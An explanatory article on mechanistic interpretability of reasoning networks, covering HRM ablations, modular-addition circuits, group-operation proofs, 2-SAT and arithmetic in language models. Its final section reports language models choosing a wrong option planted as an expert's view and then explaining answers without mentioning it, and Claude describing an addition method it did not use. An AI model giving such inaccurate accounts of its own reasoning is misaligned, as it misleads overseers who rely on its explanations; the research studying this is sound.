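In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts of the design produced the results. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without tuning, and matched it with a single round. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

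The number of rounds made a much larger difference. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with more rounds. A model trained with 16 rounds but run with only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one round.

Ge, Liao and Poggio's *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) with only the low-level module, made deeper to compensate, performed about as well as the original. Later that year ARC Prize gave its top paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters. It scored around 45 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with the 41 per cent HRM's developers had reported for their model.

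These experiments are strong evidence that a model doesn't need the two-module split to do well. But each one used a newly trained model, so they can't show what the two states do inside HRM. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* by changing the states of trained HRMs while the models ran.

On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero for a single round lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points when done in the first round and by 26 points when done in the last. Freezing the high-level state near the start lowered the share by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. When the researchers copied in the high-level state from a different puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits. The high-level state therefore seems to hold the developing solution.

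The two states had different roles in mazes. Copying in another maze's low-level state from the fifth round onwards cut the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while copying in its high-level state had little effect until the last round. The low-level state therefore seems to hold most of the path while the model is working on it. But zeroing the high-level state throughout cut the rate by 32.5 points, compared with only 8.5 for the low-level state. The model needs the high-level state to produce the final answer, even if most of the information about the particular maze is elsewhere. Using only one of the two interventions would have given a wrong account of what each state does.

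Miyanishi and Morimura's *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) tested how far a disturbance at one place spreads to others. Across two models and three kinds of puzzle, effects within the high-level module were at least as local as effects within the low-level one. This is evidence against taking a larger participation ratio as a sign that the high-level module deals with the whole grid at once.

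| Claim about HRM | Do the participation ratios support it? | Evidence from changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the two states different | Yes, because they were nearly equal before training | The states do have different effects |
| The two-module split explains the high scores | No | Single-module models did about as well |
| The high-level state plans and the low-level state handles details | No | The roles change between Sudoku and mazes |
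| The high-level state works on the whole grid | No | Its effects are at least as local as the other's |

### Reasoning or guessing

None of this shows which algorithm HRM uses. Its developers looked at the answers it would have given if stopped partway through. They thought its Sudoku strategy resembled a depth-first search, which follows one possibility until it fails and then backs up. In mazes, the model seemed to explore several paths at once and then discard the bad ones. The developers presented these interpretations as first impressions.

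Ren and Liu (2026), however, found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM, which solves 55 per cent of a set of extremely hard Sudokus, sometimes fails on a Sudoku with one blank cell. On other easy puzzles, it sometimes found the solution and then changed it to a wrong one, keeping the right answer in only about 75 per cent of them. This is probably because its training set contained only very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu added easier versions of those puzzles, the failures on simple ones disappeared and accuracy on the hard set rose to 59.9 per cent.

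The average loss fell smoothly from round to round, as if the model were improving its answer a little at a time. For individual puzzles, the loss usually dropped quickly at first, stayed flat for many rounds, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never did. Averaging can hide these sudden drops. If 16 puzzles each have 30 wrong cells and the model completely solves one more puzzle in each round, the average number of wrong cells falls steadily by about 1.9 per round, although no puzzle improves gradually.

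Ren and Liu also started the model from many different internal states. In one puzzle, states near the correct solution led to it within a round or two, while others led to a wrong answer where the model could stay stuck. The wrong answer broke fewer Sudoku rules than the answers around it. This would make sense if the model were reducing rule violations, but Ren and Liu thought it premature to say that HRM implements such an algorithm.

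Their best evidence against rule-based reasoning comes from renaming the digits, for example by swapping all the 1s and 2s. A method that used only the rules of Sudoku would solve both versions or neither, but HRM often solved only one. Running it on nine renamed versions of each puzzle and taking a vote raised its accuracy from 55 to 73.2 per cent. Adding the easier training puzzles and a vote among ten versions of the model saved during training raised it to 96.9 per cent.

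"Guessing" is a reasonable summary of this behaviour, and it led to the correct prediction that more varied attempts would help. But it isn't a mechanistic explanation. Ren and Liu treated each round as a single step and ignored the two modules, so they don't explain how the model produces a guess or what finally gets it unstuck.

Rodrigues and Kang call the same process iterative refinement that takes account of the puzzle's constraints. Most of their evidence is averaged over puzzles, which is compatible with sudden jumps in each one. Choosing between the two descriptions would require repeating the interventions just before and just after the jump in individual puzzles. Participation ratios would not help, because they combine the states from all the puzzles and discard their order.

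### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Rodrigues and Kang could often tell from HRM's hidden states whether its answer was correct. In the last round, linear probes on the high-level state predicted whether a Sudoku cell was right with 82.5 per cent accuracy and whether the model had solved a maze exactly with 77.5 per cent accuracy. Probes for broken Sudoku rules were about 88 per cent accurate on either the high-level or the low-level state.

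Unlike many studies of this kind, theirs also intervened on the model by removing the probes' directions from the activations. This had about as little effect on Sudoku and maze performance as removing random directions. The probes had therefore found information, but not directions the model specifically depended on. The model may still use that information, because if a network stores the same fact along several directions, removing one of them may change nothing.

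Sparse autoencoders were no better at finding the important parts. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. The researchers suspected that the cause was HRM's unusual training shortcut, which adjusts the weights using only the final step of each round, so they trained another version without it. Removing features from that version lowered accuracy far more, but the choice of features still made almost no difference, with a loss of 29.64 points for the most active features and 29.63 for random ones. Ranking features by their effect on the output instead of their activation might work better.

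*Tracing the Traces*, by Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, measured how a language model's hidden states move while it reasons. The measures include the distance between the first and last states and how direct the path between them is. They predicted correct answers better than the model's own confidence did, and using them to choose among several attempts reduced token use by up to 70 per cent. Choosing among attempts doesn't change anything inside the model, so this result can't show that the movement causes the correct answers. An easy problem, for example, might produce both a direct path and a correct answer.

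### Adding numbers on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic are the best candidates for complete explanations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37.

The network turns each number into an angle, much as a clock does for hours. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them:

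cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

For 9 + 7 on a twelve-hour clock, with k = 1, the angles are 270 and 210 degrees. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and −0.5. The formulas give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, so its angle is 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

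With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers would be almost tied, so the network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's activations. 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. The network computes its output from ten directions in the space of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the activations' components along these directions halved the loss. Removing those components raised it to 5.27, which is worse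 than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

The explanation also showed that the algorithm developed gradually, before the network improved on new sums. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network got the training sums right and failed on new ones. Then it suddenly got the new ones right too, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured what the loss would be if the network used only its five final frequencies. This loss began to fall well before performance on new sums improved, while the network still relied mainly on memorised answers. Performance on new sums improved only when training removed the memorised answers.

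### The clock and the pizza

Six months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add in a different way. They trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with fixed attention weights. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the second seemed to take the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

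On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8, at 240 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 480 degrees, or 120, so the answer is again 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is the exact centre. For example, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4.

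The scores for an answer c differ by one factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

A pizza network should therefore be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a clock network should not. The networks with fixed attention showed the pizza pattern. When the researchers reduced one of them to a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, on which different pairs of numbers are opposite each other, it got 91.4 per cent.

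This shows how little a high share of explained variance can mean. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, but the clock formula also explained 75 per cent. Even if a network followed the pizza formula perfectly, the clock formula would explain about 80 per cent, because the pizza formula's extra factor changes the size of the scores but never their sign. Someone who had tested only the clock formula could easily have concluded from the 75 per cent that it was approximately the right algorithm.

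Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They downloaded the trained networks and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, these neurons' inputs lay almost entirely on a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which had been taken as the sign of the pizza algorithm. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in normal training. McCracken and colleagues' *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that a single abstract algorithm covers both.

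The shared disc is strong evidence that the networks begin the calculation in the same way, but two networks with the same activations can use them differently later on. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. On a scale from 0, where distance determines the score, to 1, where it has no influence, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. So the two networks may share a first step and still differ in how they correct for distance. Whether that makes one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the explanation has to include, and predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires this detail.

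According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network trained on modular multiplication uses only a few frequencies, as in modular addition, when the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because the powers repeat every six steps. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which is modular addition. Earlier researchers had arranged the numbers by size and found that networks used all the frequencies. Their count was correct, but it made the algorithm look more complicated than it was.

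### Two explanations of shuffling, tested by proof

Shuffling is another task with exact rules. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row has the same result as a single shuffle. A network can learn to predict that single shuffle from the original two. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the result with every possible answer. Stander and colleagues' *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used an identical setup but found no matrix multiplication. Instead, each neuron corresponded to a set of related shuffles, such as the 24 that move the first object to the third place. The neuron was nearly inactive when the combined shuffle belonged to its set, and otherwise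 raised the scores of answers outside the set. With enough neurons, only the right answer would get the highest score.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and every shuffle moves these points among themselves. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points and compares a number computed from the first shuffle with one computed from the second. Together, the 25 neurons for all the pairs favour the right answer.

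This also explained the old puzzle of why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 10 points and so 100 neurons.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of the kind described earlier, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy without testing every input. They trained 100 networks and tested them on every pair of shuffles, and the average accuracy was 100 per cent.

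| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of related shuffles | 0% | Not reported |
| Pairs of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4 per cent average combines two very different groups. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. All the networks had learned the same task and had the features that both earlier teams described, but the best available explanation covered only about half of them.

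A guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. The idea about related shuffles left many of the weights unspecified, so the proof had to allow for the worst case. Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But the earlier experiments had been too lenient. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander's team on a network that the team's explanation could not describe, the results still appeared to support the explanation. The proofs revealed a gap that the interventions had missed.

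### A transformer that tries every possibility

Logical formulas require a longer calculation. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies all its clauses at once. Each formula had five variables and ten clauses, and each clause required at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "A is true or B is false". The network got 99.76 per cent of new formulas right.

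They found that the first layer collects the two conditions of each clause in one place. The second layer then uses 34 of its 512 neurons to test the formula against possible assignments of true and false to the five variables, which have 32 such assignments. Each of these neurons responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and if any one of them activates strongly, the network answers "satisfiable".

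Computer scientists know much faster methods for 2-SAT, but with so few variables the network can try every assignment. With 20 variables, there would be more than a million to try. This limitation is clear from the algorithm but not from the network's nearly perfect score.

The explanation of the first layer identified every clause correctly on the test formulas, as long as the order of the two conditions didn't matter. The second layer was harder, and Palumbo and colleagues described its neurons in two ways. The simpler one lists assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active if the formula satisfies any of them. The other uses decision trees, which can also include assignments that make the neuron less active. The percentages below are upper limits on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence.

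| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of which neurons are strongly active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes when the description replaces the neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, without boosting the activations | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists were worse at predicting the neurons but better at reproducing the network's answer. Many of their mistakes evidently don't affect the answer, since one active neuron is enough to determine it. Which description is better depends on whether the aim is to explain the answer or the neurons.

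The last row points to a more serious gap. The descriptions specify only whether a neuron is strongly active, so the researchers had to choose a number to put back into the network. They counted a neuron as strongly active above 0.5, but the replacement worked well only when they set such neurons to 2. The explanation captures the algorithm's logic but not how strongly the neurons must respond for it to work.

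### Arithmetic in large language models

Language models can also add, though nobody trained them to do only that. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (October 2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that the models they studied used many neurons that each applied a rough rule, rather than a single procedure. A rule might raise the scores of answers in a certain range, for example 150 to 180, or answers with a certain remainder, for example even numbers. No single rule is enough, but many of them support the right answer. Switching off the neurons for one rule mainly reduced accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied.

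A collection of rules like this explains the answer to a particular sum fairly well. Predicting when it will fail is much harder, because that requires knowing all the rules and how strongly each one affects the answer. With the clock algorithm, one formula covers every pair of numbers.

Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., March 2025) traced how the model's internal features influence one another on single prompts. The researchers replaced the MLP neurons with learned features, drew a graph of the connections that mattered most for the next token, and tested parts of the graph by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer, another computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95.

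The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, its graphs left out much of the computation. They include error terms for what the learned features don't reproduce, and they don't explain why attention heads attend to one token rather than another. The researchers also chose the published cases from their successes, so the success rate of about a quarter is more useful than the number of impressive examples.

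The one-quarter rate is also only for short prompts. When a model reasons for thousands of tokens, it computes each one separately, and a graph for one token doesn't explain why the model later changes its approach.

Researchers have mostly studied longer reasoning by reading what the model wrote. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) calls this subjective and likely to miss subtle or spread-out patterns. It instead sorts reasoning steps into categories automatically, aiming to cover every kind of step with as little overlap as possible. The researchers then added vectors matching these categories to the activations of language models that had no special training in reasoning. On maths problems, this closed up to 91 per cent of the performance gap between these models and models with such training, while changing the activations on only about 12 per cent of tokens.

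This is better evidence than a probe, because changing the activations changed the performance. It suggests that the ordinary models could already carry out the steps and mainly needed prompting at the right time. But finding a vector that makes a model check its work doesn't show how the model checks it, just as pressing a calculator's square-root button doesn't show how the calculator finds the root.

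### Why written reasoning is not a mechanistic explanation

Tracing circuits is still necessary when a model can describe how it reached an answer, because the description may not match what the model did. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but it isn't the one the researchers had found inside the model. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and had learned to add separately.

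A written explanation is another output of the network, so it needs explaining too, and it doesn't specify which parts of the network do what. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, examined what evidence would show that a model's explanation draws on the cause of its answer. He gave language models multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate at which they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then explained their answers, three of the four he tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent.

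The explanations were clearly incomplete, and there were two possible reasons. A model might make up a plausible justification from the answer alone, or it might use the expert's opinion when writing the explanation without mentioning it. The text would look the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals.

He considered three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept, and matched each with a control that could show it to be misleading:

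- A few parts of the model carry most of the effect. The control is to test other parts that are equally important in general.
- Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation. The control is to copy activations from a question where the expert chose a different option.
- A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert chose, and changing it affects the explanation. The control is to find a direction in exactly the same way after scrambling the labels.

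In one model, the third control showed that most of the effect of changing a direction had nothing to do with which option the expert had chosen. The direction predicted the expert's choice very well, and changing it had a much larger effect than changing a random direction, which most researchers would have counted as a success. But the direction found with scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. HRM's probe directions had failed even the easier comparison with random directions.

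None of the three kinds of evidence held up in the three main models. A fourth model passed one test, but the real intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, which might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the explanations are made up. A failed test shows only that the method didn't establish a connection, and the model might still use the information in a way the method can't detect.

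His experiments cover explanations that a model gives after answering. When a model writes its reasoning before answering, it reads that text as it continues, so the text can be part of what causes the answer. Researchers can test this by changing "the train takes 3 hours" to "the train takes 4 hours" in the model's reasoning and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the model probably got the answer in some other way.

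Passing this test would show that the model uses what it wrote, which is useful to anyone monitoring it, but not how the model got from each line to the next. In the Claude example, a written solution might contain the line "36 + 59 = 95", and the answer might depend on it completely, but the text would not show the two paths that produced the 95.
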